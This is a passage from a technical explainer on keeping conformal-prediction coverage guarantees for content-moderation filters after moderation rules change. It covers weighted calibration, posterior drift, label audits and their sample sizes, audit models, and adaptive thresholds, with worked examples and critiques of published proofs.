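where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities in the old and new traffic. Only relative weights matter, so a political comment can count as 2 and any other comment as 1. For each incoming comment, the method has three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the calibration comments and the incoming comment, and divide each weight by the total to get its share.
2. Place each calibration comment's share at its score. Place the incoming comment's share at infinity, because nobody knows its correct label yet.
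3. Set the threshold at the lowest score where the shares up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

In the nine-comment example, suppose the two comments with the highest scores, 0.60 and 0.70, are political and the incoming comment is not. The weights add up to 7 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 12. The eight lowest scores hold 9/12, or 75%, of the weight, which no longer reaches the 80% target. The threshold therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

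The proof differs from the ordinary one in only one step. Suppose we see all ten comments with their labels but don't know which one has just arrived. If they all come from the same distribution, each has probability 1/10 of being the incoming one. If the incoming comment comes from different traffic, each comment's probability is proportional to its density ratio. Using these probabilities in place of 1/10 keeps coverage at least 1 − α for any score, as long as every text in the new traffic could also have occurred in the old.

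Unequal weights make coverage more variable, as a smaller calibration set would. A common estimate of that smaller set's size is (Σw)² / Σw². For the nine comments, this is 121/15, or about eight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. After they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true density ratio and to 91.0% with a ratio estimated from a classifier's odds, an approach Ai and Ren later used. Even with only five input variables, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities.

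### Weights for changed labels

A weight that depends only on the text can't correct for a change in how moderators label it. The general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues also allows weights that depend on both the text and the label. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) compared the two kinds in a simulation where both inputs and outcomes shifted. With a 90% target, coverage was 75.5% without weights, 81.5% with weights for the inputs alone, and 90.4% with joint weights.

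Choi estimated the joint weights without any new labels. The method assumes a formula for the shift and fits it to the new inputs, so it works only if the change in outcomes also changes the inputs. When Choi removed that connection, coverage with the estimated weights fell to 72.7%, while the true weights still gave about 90%.

Rewriting a rule is a case of posterior drift because it changes the labels but not the incoming comments. Han and colleagues count Wang and Qiao's result among those that need a known or estimable link between old and new data. Here, the newly labelled comments provide that link.

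### The algorithm

The method aims for coverage within each class, which for a safety filter includes the unsafe class. Ideally, the filter would put "unsafe" in a comment's set whenever η_new(x) is above some threshold t\*. A platform with few new labels can't estimate η_new well, but it has a classifier that estimates η_old. If the drift preserves the order, the comments with η_new(x) above t\* are exactly those with η_old(x) above another threshold, t = φ(t\*), so the platform can keep its classifier and only has to find t.

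1. Split the old labelled comments in half and train a classifier on one half.
2. For each class, pool that class's comments from the other half with its comments from the new sample.
3. Score each comment in the pool by the classifier's probability for the class.
4. Weight each comment using w(x), which is now the probability of the text within the class under the new standard divided by the same probability under the old one.
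5. Set the threshold so that a share α of the weight lies below it.
6. Include the class in an incoming comment's set if the classifier's probability for it exceeds the threshold.

A high score now means that the label fits, the opposite of the scores used so far.

#### Computing the weights

Because the pool mixes comments from both standards, a comment's share is no longer simply proportional to its density ratio. Suppose the pool has n_new comments labelled under the new standard. Together with the incoming one, n_new + 1 comments come from the new standard. Someone who sees only the texts has to consider every way of choosing which ones those are, and the probability of each choice is proportional to the product of the chosen ratios. The probability that comment i is the incoming one is therefore proportional to

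w(xᵢ) × e_k(ratios of all the other comments), with k = n_new

where e_k is the sum of all products of k different ratios.

For example, suppose the calibration set contains two old comments with ratio 1 and one newly labelled comment with ratio 2, and the incoming comment has ratio 4. Each old comment gets 1 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 7, the newly labelled one gets 2 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 12, and the incoming one gets 4 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 16. The total is 42, so their shares are 17%, 17%, 29% and 38%. If all three calibration comments had been old, the incoming comment's share would have been 4/8, or 50%.

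With 250 old and 100 new comments in a class, about the sizes in Wang and Qiao's simulation, each e_k is a sum of more than 10⁸⁹ products. They avoid listing them by using Newton's identities, which build each sum from smaller ones:

e_k = (1/k) × Σ (−1)^(i−1) × e_(k−i) × p_i, for i from 1 to k

Here e₀ is 1 and p_i is the sum of the i-th powers of the ratios. For the four ratios above, p₁ = 8 and p₂ = 22, so e₂ = (8 × 8 − 22)/2 = 21. Doubling this gives the total of 42 without writing out any products. (The alternating signs can magnify rounding errors in large pools. Adding one comment at a time avoids this, because the new e_k is the previous e_k plus the comment's ratio times the previous e_(k−1).)

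Wang and Qiao prove in their first theorem that overall coverage is at least 1 − α if the drift preserves the order in every class and the density ratios exist. They derive it from a lemma that guarantees coverage for each class separately, which is a stronger result.

#### A sign error in the threshold

Tibshirani and colleagues place the incoming comment's share at plus infinity, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. In Wang and Qiao's version, a higher threshold makes the sets smaller, so the share belongs at minus infinity, but their formula puts it at plus infinity. Their proof negates the scores to apply the earlier result but doesn't negate the infinity.

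For example, with ten unsafe comments of equal weight and a 90% target, those ten and the incoming comment each have a 9.1% share. If the incoming comment's share is at minus infinity, the threshold is the lowest of the ten scores, and an incoming unsafe comment reaches it with probability 10/11, or 91%. If the share is at plus infinity, the lowest score has only 9.1% of the weight, less than the required 10%, so the threshold moves up to the second-lowest score and coverage falls to 9/11, or 82%.

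*Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026), which also takes a threshold from the lower tail, uses minus infinity. The correction leaves the rest of the method intact. It matters most for types of comments that have become much more common in the unsafe class, because their shares are large. If an incoming comment has a 15% share and the target is 90%, the corrected rule always includes "unsafe", but the printed rule may leave it out.

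### Tests with synthetic drift

Wang and Qiao tested the method on simulated data with three classes, repeating each setting 1,000 times. To create drift, they raised the posteriors of two classes to a power between 1 and 2, gave the remaining probability to the third class, and drew new labels from these changed probabilities. For example, a power of 2 reduces a 50% chance of being in the first class to 25%.

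They also used 1,013 records of pregnant women in rural Bangladesh, which health workers had labelled by level of risk. For this test, they created drift by raising probabilities to the power of 1.2, which turns 50% into about 44%. The target coverage was 90% in both tests.

| Method | Simulation, true ratios | Simulation, estimated ratios | Health records, estimated ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Qiao, old and new labels | 93.2% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
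| Weighted conformal prediction, old labels | 86.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, new labels | 88.5% (uses no ratios) | 88.5% (uses no ratios) | 85.4% (uses no ratios) |

The pooled method came close to its target even when it estimated the ratios. The comparison with the other two methods is less convincing, because in theory neither should have fallen short in the simulation's first column. Wang and Qiao attribute ordinary conformal prediction's shortfall to only having about 100 new labels per class, but its guarantee holds on average for any number of labels. Weighted conformal prediction has the same guarantee when it uses the true ratio for each class, and their description suggests that it did.

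The way they computed the thresholds may explain part of the gap. With 100 labels in a class, putting the incoming example's share at plus infinity gives 90/101, or 89.1%. They left this share out of their own method's threshold for speed, calling the risk negligible. Their algorithm also excludes a class whose probability equals the threshold, and their classifier, which combines decision trees, can give many examples the same probability. Any of these choices can lower coverage.

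Since the researchers designed the drift to preserve the ranking, the tests don't show how often a real change of standard preserves it. Claude Haiku's labels for news comments, for example, produced a quite different ranking from the crowd's labels.

### What the ranking assumption contributes

The proof of the coverage theorem does not use the ranking assumption. If the density ratios are correct and the incoming comment's share is placed at minus infinity, the guarantee holds for any score, even one that ranks comments at random. The ranking determines how large the sets have to be.

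Scott's rule flags the comments with the highest posterior. This catches the most unsafe comments for a given number of flags, so it also reaches a given unsafe-class coverage with the fewest flags. If the drift preserves the order of the posteriors, the old classifier still selects the right comments, apart from its estimation errors.

The earlier example of a tightened standard shows what happens when the ranking is not preserved. Out of 10,000 comments, 500 were already unsafe, and a new ban adds another 500. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish the newly banned comments from permitted ones at any threshold. To cover 900 of the 1,000 unsafe comments, the filter must cover at least 400 of the newly banned ones, even if it covers all 500 of the others. A threshold low enough to include "unsafe" for 80% of the newly banned comments also includes it for 80% of the 9,000 safe ones. The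 filter then meets its 90% target, but it can approve only about 1,900 of the 10,000 comments without review, down from 8,600 before the ban.

#### Preserving the order at one threshold

The filter uses only one threshold per class, so it doesn't need the whole ranking. Wang and Qiao therefore introduce a weaker assumption, that every comment above the threshold still outranks every comment below it. If the threshold is 0.30, comments with old posteriors of 0.60 and 0.80 may swap places, and so may comments at 0.05 and 0.20. The drift in the health records satisfied this assumption for most but not all thresholds.

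The vermin comment still violates it, because it moves from below any useful threshold to above many comments that the old classifier flags.

A second theorem, which also uses the weaker assumption, describes the sets that the algorithm converges to as data accumulate. If the classifier is accurate, the weights are bounded and few comments lie near the threshold, the estimated region for each class approaches the region that the exact old posterior would give. The error from calibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the total number of old and new calibration labels. The ranking assumption is needed to make that region the best one under the new standard.

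#### Improving the scores

Because coverage does not depend on the ranking, a platform may also change the scores to suit the new standard. Choi tried this by using the estimated density ratio both to weight the calibration examples and to adjust the classifier's probabilities. In a simulation with three classes, weighting alone gave 92.4% coverage with an average of 1.45 labels per set. Also adjusting the probabilities reduced the average to 1.22 labels, but coverage fell to 81.4%. With the true ratios, both methods gave 90.3% coverage, and the adjusted sets were slightly smaller. Adjusted scores therefore preserve coverage when the ratio is right, but they can make errors in an estimated ratio reduce coverage more.

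### The density ratio requires new labels

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text within the unsafe class is the text's overall probability times its posterior, divided by the share of unsafe comments. Let π_old and π_new be that share under the two standards. Dividing the new version by the old one gives

w(x) = [q(x) / p(x)] × [η_new(x) / η_old(x)] × [π_old / π_new]

If the traffic has not changed, the first bracket equals 1 and

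w(x) = [η_new(x) / η_old(x)] × [π_old / π_new]

The old data give the old posterior, η_old, and the old share of unsafe comments, π_old. Estimating their new values requires labels made under the new standard.

The ratios can be very uneven. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are like the vermin comment, and their posterior rises from 0.02 to 0.95. About 10 of them were labeled "unsafe" in December, alongside 490 other unsafe comments whose posteriors stay the same. Each of the 10 now counts 47.5 times as much as each of the 490. By the formula for equivalent sample size, the 500 old unsafe labels are equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones. The result also depends heavily on the 0.02, since the weight doubles if the true figure is 0.01.

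Wang and Qiao estimate the ratio in the same way as Tibshirani and colleagues, but separately for each class. They train a classifier to tell newly labelled members of the class from old ones and use its odds as the ratio. (As they describe it, the odds are the wrong way up and would give the inverse of the ratio. Since their estimated weights worked about as well as one would hope, this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

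This step is somewhat circular. Coverage depends on a comment only through its score, so the platform needs only the ratio of each score's new frequency to its old frequency in the unsafe class. But a platform that knew the new distribution of scores could read the threshold directly from it. The old labels add precision only if the ratio is simple enough to estimate well from a few new labels.

If drift preserves the ranking of harms and the traffic is unchanged, a single increasing curve turns η_old into η_new. The platform could fit this curve instead of a ratio that varies freely with the text. Wang and Qiao do not use their assumption in this way.

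#### When the estimate is wrong

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the cost of a wrong ratio in ordinary weighted conformal prediction. If ŵ is the estimate, coverage falls below its target by at most

Δ = ½ × E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

where the average is over the old distribution and both ratios average 1. Choi applies the same bound to weights that depend on text and label together.

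Wang and Qiao cite this result and state a bound of the same form, using the class with the largest error. However, the original result assumes that every calibration example comes from the old distribution, and their pool also contains newly labelled comments. An error in the ratio affects each of these new comments as well as the incoming one, so the same argument allows a coverage loss of (n_new + 1) × Δ. With 100 new labels and a Δ of 1%, the allowed loss is 101%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the published proof does not establish that.

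Their experiments also appear to use the same new labels both to estimate the ratio and to calibrate. Lei and Candès keep the two sets of data separate, as does Choi, and their proofs rely on that separation.

#### Items that were never unsafe before

If moderators under the old standard never labelled a type of comment unsafe, η_old(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. The coverage theorem excludes this case, so its guarantee does not apply when a platform bans something its moderators had always allowed.

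Lei and Candès treat an undefined ratio as infinite, which gives the incoming item all the weight. In a safety filter, the prediction set for every comment of the new type then includes "unsafe". Coverage still holds, but the platform can't approve any of these comments automatically. The platform also has to recognise the new type, because an estimated ratio will usually be finite.

The pooled method does slightly better if the sample of new labels contains comments of the banned type. As their ratio grows without limit, each such comment's share approaches 1/(n_new + 1), where n_new is the number of new unsafe labels. This is the same share it would have if the platform calibrated on the new labels alone.

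### Several harm categories

With two labels, a drift that preserves the order for "unsafe" also preserves it for "safe", because the two posteriors sum to 1. Wang and Qiao point out that this no longer holds with three or more classes.

Suppose a platform labels comments as hate, harassment or allowed, and moves insults against political groups from harassment to hate.

| | Hate | Harassment | Allowed |
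|---|---|---|---|
| Political insult, old standard | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Political insult, new standard | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Insult against a private person, both standards | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Under both standards, the political insult ranks above the personal one for hate and below it for "allowed". Their order for harassment reverses when the standard changes. A filter that reports categories would have to enlarge its sets for harassment or retrain its classifier, even though its ranking for hate is still correct. For a filter that only separates safe from unsafe, there would be no drift, because each insult's total chance of being unsafe stays the same.

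The drift in Wang and Qiao's simulation could have had the same problem. An example that certainly belongs to the first class and one that is equally likely to belong to the first or the second both have an old posterior of zero for the third class. Squaring the posteriors of the first two classes leaves the third with 0% for the first example and 50% for the second, so no function of the old third-class posterior can give the new one. The simulation avoids such pairs because only one of its five input variables carries any information about the class. Safety categories overlap in more complicated ways, so a platform would have to check that the order is preserved for each one.

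### A stricter cut-off and a new ban

Whether the old labels are still useful depends on how the platform tightened its standard. In the earlier example of a stricter cut-off, the log-odds of every comment rise by 2. The ratio η_new / η_old is then 4.5 for a comment with an old posterior of 10% and 1.1 for one at 90%, and it never exceeds e², or about 7.4. If 400 old unsafe comments had posteriors of 90% and another 100 had posteriors of 10%, the 500 labels would be worth about 310 equally weighted ones, compared with 40 for the new ban. The stricter cut-off also leaves the ranking of comments unchanged, so the old classifier still produces efficient sets.

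This depends on raters disagreeing often enough. In Ding and colleagues' test set, items of low severity are never unsafe under the loose standard, so their ratio is undefined, as it is for a new ban. The old classifier may still rank these items sensibly if it gives them higher probabilities than benign items.

The old labels are therefore less useful after a rule change when moderators applied the old rule consistently. If they had flagged comments like the vermin comment 0.1% of the time instead of 2%, η_new / η_old would be 950 instead of 47.5.

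| Change | Density ratio for newly unsafe items | Old classifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter cut-off, raters often disagree | Defined and moderate | Still correct if errors are equally large for every item |
| Stricter cut-off, raters always agree | Undefined | May still be useful |
| New ban on content that some raters already flagged | Defined but very large | Wrong for the banned content |
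| New ban on content that nobody flagged | Undefined | Wrong for the banned content |

When the ratio is undefined or very large, the platform can calibrate on the new labels alone, which requires neither the ratio nor any assumption about the ranking. If the old ranking is also wrong, the platform has to use some of those labels to retrain the classifier, because recalibration alone would send most comments to moderators.

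## How many new labels are needed

A platform that calibrates on new labels alone needs moderators to produce them. It already has its old labels and as many unlabelled new comments as it wants. But Han and colleagues prove that, unless some assumption links the old and new standards, no method that uses only this data can both cover every class and keep its prediction sets as small as possible.

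### Two standards that fit the same data

The proof compares two possible new standards. Let A be one group of comments, such as insults against political parties. Under the first standard every comment in A is safe, and under the second every comment in A is unsafe. The standards agree about all other comments. The old labels and the unlabelled new comments are the same in both cases, so a method that sees nothing else must return the same sets. (If it makes random choices, the probabilities are the same.)

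Suppose that, of 10,000 comments, 500 are unsafe only under the second standard (the set A) and another 500 are unsafe under both. Under the second standard, 1,000 comments are unsafe, so a 90% coverage target for that class allows 100 misses. Even if all 100 misses fall in A, the prediction sets for the other 400 comments in A must include "unsafe". If the first standard applies instead, those 400 comments are permitted, but the platform sends them to moderators or, where the prediction set contains only "unsafe", removes them.

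In general, let m be the share of comments in A and μ the share of comments outside A that are unsafe. The average number of unnecessary labels per comment is at least

β = m − α(m + μ)

which is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.04 in the example. This cost is positive only when A makes up more than a share α of the enlarged unsafe class. A filter can miss a smaller category entirely and still meet its target.

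A filter that always returns both labels is valid under both standards, so the result only limits how useful the sets can be. It does not rule out methods that assume constant error rates or a preserved ranking, because those assumptions exclude one of the two standards in advance. It also does not imply that every method without new labels fails after every change, since the old threshold may work well if the first standard is the real one.

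The policy team may know which comments its new rule affects, and this knowledge would distinguish the two standards. But deciding whether the rule affects a particular comment is the same work as labelling it.

### The label audit

Han and colleagues propose a label audit, which means labelling a fresh random sample of deployment items under the new standard. Nine unsafe labels are enough to set an ordinary classwise threshold with a 90% target, but the guarantee is an average over all the samples the platform might have drawn. With nine labels, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and the chance that it covers less than 90% of the unsafe class is 0.9⁹, or 39%. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) found in ImageNet experiments that with fewer calibration labels, coverage varied more between runs and prediction sets were larger.

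The audit limits the chance of an unlucky sample. The user chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the procedure fails, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect m new labels from each class and compute the score of each item with its new label.
2. Give each of the K classes an error budget of δ/(2K). With two classes and 95% confidence, that is 1.25%.
3. Find the smallest rank k such that a binomial count, with m trials and success probability 1 − α, reaches k with a probability no larger than the budget.
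4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold for that class. If no rank qualifies, set the threshold to infinity, so that every prediction set includes the class.

To see why this works, imagine the ideal threshold, which covers exactly 90% of the unsafe class. Each audited unsafe comment scores below it with probability 90%. The chosen threshold can be too low only if at least k of the m scores lie below the ideal one, and step 3 keeps the probability of that within the budget. The argument makes no assumption about the old standard or the drift. (The budget is δ/(2K) rather than δ/K because the other half of δ covers the opposite error, a threshold that is much too high.)

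#### The smallest useful audit

The highest rank available is m. All m scores fall below the ideal threshold with probability (1 − α)^m, so a finite threshold requires

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K), or m ≥ ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α)

For two classes and 95% confidence, a 90% target gives ln(0.0125)/ln(0.9) = 41.6, so the audit needs 42 labels per class. A 95% target gives 85.4, so the audit needs 86 per class. A platform that wants a guarantee only for the unsafe class, and only against a threshold that is too low, can assign the whole 5% to that one error. It needs 29 unsafe labels for a 90% target and 59 for a 95% target.

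These minimum audits produce large sets. With 42 labels the threshold is the highest score in the sample, which covers 97.7% of the unsafe class on average when the platform asked for 90%. The surplus shrinks slowly:

| New unsafe labels | Rank of the threshold | Average unsafe-class coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 97 | 96.0% |
| 200 | 190 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 922 | 92.1% |

Halving the surplus takes about four times as many labels. By a normal approximation, a platform needs roughly 4,500 labels per class to be 95% confident that coverage in both classes lies between 90% and 92%.

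Han and colleagues also show that no procedure can avoid this growth. To find the ideal thresholds to within ε, any method needs a number of new labels proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, even with unlimited old labels and unlimited unlabelled comments. Their proof uses pure posterior drift, comparing two new standards applied to the same items. An item with score x between 0 and 1 has posterior ½ + a(½ − x) under one standard and ½ − a(½ − x) under the other. When a is small, the two ideal thresholds are close together and the label distributions are nearly the same, so only a large sample can distinguish the standards. With K harm categories, the number of labels needed per category also grows in proportion to log K, because every threshold has to be right at once.

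### Finding unsafe comments to label

Moderators do not know a comment's class until they label it. If 1% of comments are unsafe, a random sample must contain 4,200 comments to include 42 unsafe ones on average, and about half of such samples will include fewer than 42. The table shows how many comments moderators would have to read to get a finite threshold for the unsafe class.

| Coverage target | Unsafe labels needed | Comments on average, 1% unsafe | Comments for a 95% chance of enough, 1% unsafe | Comments on average, 0.29% unsafe |
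|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42 | 4,200 | 5,300 | 14,500 |
| 95% | 86 | 8,600 | 10,200 | 29,700 |
| 99% | 437 | 43,700 | 47,200 | 150,700 |

The last column uses the rate of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated. Han and colleagues give a simpler and more cautious formula that keeps the combined risk, of finding too few unsafe comments or of drawing misleading ones, within δ. If the audit needs b labels from a class that makes up a share π of traffic, it is enough to label

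N = max(2b, 8 ln(2K/δ)) / π

comments. Splitting δ between the two risks raises b from 42 to 49, so at 1% unsafe the formula gives 9,800 comments for a 90% target.

Rare classes also increased the number of labels needed in a simulation with 345 classes, the most common of which was ten times as frequent as the rarest. An audit that could choose which classes to sample needed 91 labels from each. When the researchers drew the same total number of labels at random, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

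An audit needs labels for comments that the filter does not flag, even though far fewer of those are unsafe. In the earlier example of a tightened standard, the filter gives the set {unsafe} to 450 of the 500 comments that were already unsafe, but to only 50 of the 500 newly banned ones. A sample of only flagged comments would suggest that the filter covers the whole unsafe class, when it covers half. A platform can reasonably label flagged comments more often than others if it samples both groups with known probabilities and weights the results accordingly. Yue's Threadsafe method does this for totals, but Han and colleagues' proof would need extending because it requires a simple random sample from each class.

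### Tests on movements and images

Han and colleagues tested how well old labels work when the data change. They used recordings of human movements and collections of images, with a 90% target and a fixed classifier. In each case they calibrated on the old data, first with a single threshold and then with one per class.

| Change | Overall coverage, single → classwise | Worst class, single → classwise | Labels per set, single → classwise |
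|---|---|---|---|
| Movements, different people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Movements, different dataset and sensor | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

On a different dataset and sensor, the movement classifier's overall coverage fell to about 50%, and the filter almost never covered one of the five actions. Classwise thresholds made no real difference there. They helped a great deal in the move from clip art to photographs, where one class had been covered only 19.2% of the time despite overall coverage of 98.1%. With sketches, they raised coverage of the worst class but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0% and nearly tripled the size of the sets. Han and colleagues found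 nothing in the old thresholds that would have let a user predict which of these outcomes would occur.

They also measured how much new labels help, using 60 kinds of movement. With 19 new labels per class, ordinary classwise calibration had 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% using the old labels. It overtook the old labels at about 42 new labels per class. With 60 classes, the audit needs 74 labels per class before every threshold is finite. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration at 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large at 149. Much of that difference comes from protecting 60 classes at once, which a filter with only two classes does not need to do.

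None of these datasets contains safety labels, and the main change in each is in the inputs. Picking up a cup, for example, is the same action whichever sensor records it. The experiments therefore show that overall coverage can hide a failing class after a shift, but not how often rewriting a rule has that effect. The audit's guarantee also applies to text, but the size of its sets for a moderation filter would depend on the classifier's scores, and nobody appears to have tested this.

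### Learning where the old classifier fails

An audit corrects the threshold but not the scores, so after a new ban the filter may still send most comments to moderators. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the new labels to improve the scores without retraining the classifier:

1. Split the newly labelled items into two halves.
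2. On the first half, train a small model to predict whether the old classifier's top label is correct. They call it an audit model. Its inputs can include the text and the old classifier's confidence.
3. Convert its prediction r(x), the estimated probability that the old classifier is right, into new label probabilities.
4. Calibrate on the second half with these new probabilities.

With two labels, step 3 sets the new probability of "unsafe" to r(x) if the old classifier labels x "unsafe", and to 1 − r(x) if it labels x "safe". The old classifier gives the vermin comment a probability of 0.35 and so labels it safe. If the audit model estimates that the classifier is right about such comments only 5% of the time, their probability of being unsafe becomes 0.95. The method can therefore correct a ranking that a new ban has made wrong. As the amount of new data grows, an accurate audit model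 recovers the new posterior exactly.

The method guarantees overall coverage of at least 1 − α under the new standard. This holds for any drift, even with a bad audit model, because the method calibrates on the second half of the new labels. A second version adds guarantees for groups of items that the audit model rates as reliable or unreliable. Neither version guarantees coverage for the unsafe class. However, the label audit of Han and colleagues works with any fixed scores, so a platform could apply it to these new scores, as long as it uses labels that did not train the audit model.

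One test had two labels, as a safety filter does. A classifier trained to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital was given a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. All the methods below calibrated on new labels and reached about 90% coverage overall. The table shows their coverage on images where Zhou and colleagues estimated, from similar images, that the old classifier was right at most a third of the time.

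| | Difficult images, 500 new labels | Labels per set, 500 new labels | Difficult images, 2,000 new labels | Labels per set, 2,000 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 19.7% | 1.04 | 24.1% | 1.04 |
| Retrained classifier | 88.8% | 1.25 | 91.1% | 1.13 |
| Old classifier with audit model | 78.8% | 1.05 | 89.7% | 1.03 |

More calibration labels barely helped the old classifier, since its scores for these images were wrong. The retrained classifier had the best coverage, but with 500 labels, at least a quarter of its prediction sets contained both possible labels, which in moderation would mean human review. The audit model came close to the retrained classifier's coverage once it had 2,000 labels, and its sets stayed small throughout.

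Zhou and colleagues also describe two cases of pure posterior drift, where only the labels change and the inputs stay the same. In both, the new labels are more random, either equally across the input space or increasingly towards one end of it. A rule change that reverses the labels of one kind of comment is a different problem, and a harder one when that kind is rare. If 1% of comments are unsafe and half of those are newly banned, 2,000 new labels include about ten newly banned comments. The half of the sample used to train the audit model has about five of them, which is very little to learn a category from, and the other half has only about ten unsafe comments of any kind. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on the quality of the audit model.

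### Calibrating on a classifier's own labels

Pseudo-calibration avoids new labels altogether by letting the existing classifier label the new inputs. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least

1 − α − L − Sρ

where L measures the classifier's errors on the old data, ρ is the average distance that the inputs of a class have moved, and S is how quickly the classifier's scores can change with the input. The proof assumes that every class is as common as before. A ban that doubles the unsafe class violates this, although they mention that an extra total variation term can allow for it. The newly banned comments also count as a large movement of the unsafe class, which makes the bound weak.

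Coverage under the basic version also cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. The predicted label always has the lowest score, so calibrating on predicted labels sets a threshold so low that only predicted labels can meet it. Every set then contains either that one label or nothing. In the example of a tightened standard, the filter correctly labels 86% of all comments and 50% of unsafe ones, so pseudo-calibration could not exceed those coverage rates at any target.

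On small colour photographs with a target of 80%, the basic version covered 70.0% after slight distortion and 29.1% after heavy distortion. Keeping the old threshold would have given 75.9% and 30.0%. Siahkali and colleagues improve on the basic version by replacing the classifier's label with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. Coverage rose to 90.1% and 78.4%, and the sets contained an average of 1.5 and 4.8 of the ten labels. On heavily distorted handwritten digits, the improved version covered only 52.5%. This version would help little with the vermin comment if the classifier were confident that such comments are safe, because it randomises only the uncertain cases.

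*Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (Flechsig and Pilz, 2025) proves a simpler bound. If the classifier is wrong about a share e of new items, calibrating without labels gives coverage of at least 1 − α − e. With e at 14% and α at 5%, coverage is at least 81%. But e must be the error rate under the new standard, which a platform can only measure with new labels.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

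A language model that has the new rules in its prompt is a better source of labels than the old classifier, but its errors may follow a pattern, as Claude Haiku's did with the word "you". Prediction-powered inference corrects for such errors with a small set of human labels, as Threadsafe does. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to coverage. Their estimate of the miss rate, the share of sets that do not contain the correct label, is

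miss rate on model labels + (miss rate on human labels − miss rate on model labels)

The first term comes from a large sample that only the model has labelled, and the difference in brackets from a small sample with both kinds of label.

Suppose a language model labels 20,000 comments under the January rules, and the filter's sets miss the model's label 11% of the time. Moderators and the model then both label another 500 comments. The sets miss the moderators' label for 68 of them (13.6%) and the model's label for 54 (10.8%). The correction is the difference, 2.8 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate is 13.8% and the estimated coverage is 86.2%.

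Here too the model's errors cancel on average and affect only the precision. The variance is

Var(model miss) / N + Var(human miss − model miss) / n

with N comments in the large sample and n in the small one. In the example, suppose every set has one label and the moderators and the model disagree on 26 of the 500 comments. The standard error is then about 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone, so the 500 human labels are worth about 1,100.

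An estimate that uses a poor model can be worse than one that uses no model. If the disagreement rate were 20%, as it was between Haiku and the crowd, the standard error would be about 2.0 points, and the platform would do better to use only its moderators' labels. It can check this from the small sample before choosing.

Einbinder and colleagues also use the estimate to choose a threshold. They start with a threshold high enough that every set contains every label, lower it step by step, and stop before an upper confidence bound on the miss rate reaches α. As with a label audit, this guarantees that coverage meets its target with a chosen confidence. Guarantees that hold for any sample size require wide margins. With 500 human labels and no model labels, the simplest bound they describe adds 5.5 points to the estimated miss rate at 95% confidence, while a normal approximation adds 2.5. They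 note that prediction-powered versions of such bounds are often too cautious as well, and design a tighter one for outcomes that are either a hit or a miss.

The gain may be small for unsafe-class coverage. If 1% of comments are unsafe, 500 human labels include about five unsafe ones. A model that recognises unsafe comments reliably supplies another 200 from its 20,000 labels, and the correction is minor. But if the model misses a new category that makes up half of the unsafe class, the whole correction depends on two or three comments in the human sample. The method also leaves the ranking of comments unchanged, so after a new ban the prediction sets may be valid but too large to use.

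The human labels have to follow the new rules and come from current traffic. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions variants that allow for covariate shift or label shift, but a change in the rules is neither kind of shift.

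## Keeping coverage while the standard keeps changing

A label audit restores coverage under one version of the rules. If the platform bans insults against political parties in January, revises the ban in March and hires new moderators in May, it needs three audits. The platform has no coverage guarantee between each change and the end of the next audit. Some methods avoid this gap by running continuously. They update the threshold after every label, request labels for a small random share of comments, or include the current rules in the classifier's input.

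### Updating the threshold after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target error rate α fixed but calibrate with a working rate α_t that changes after every comment. The set for comment t contains the labels that an ordinary conformal filter would include at error rate α_t. Once the platform learns the correct label, it sets

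α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. With a 10% target, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which enlarges later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine hits cancel out.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T comments,

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

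The working rate α_t can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, every set contains all labels, so the filter can't miss and α_t rises. When it is above 1, every set is empty, so the filter always misses and α_t falls. If α_t starts at 0.1, the average miss rate is therefore within 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T, of the target, which is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 comments. This bound requires no assumptions about the comments, the labels or the drift, so it would hold even if the rules changed every day.

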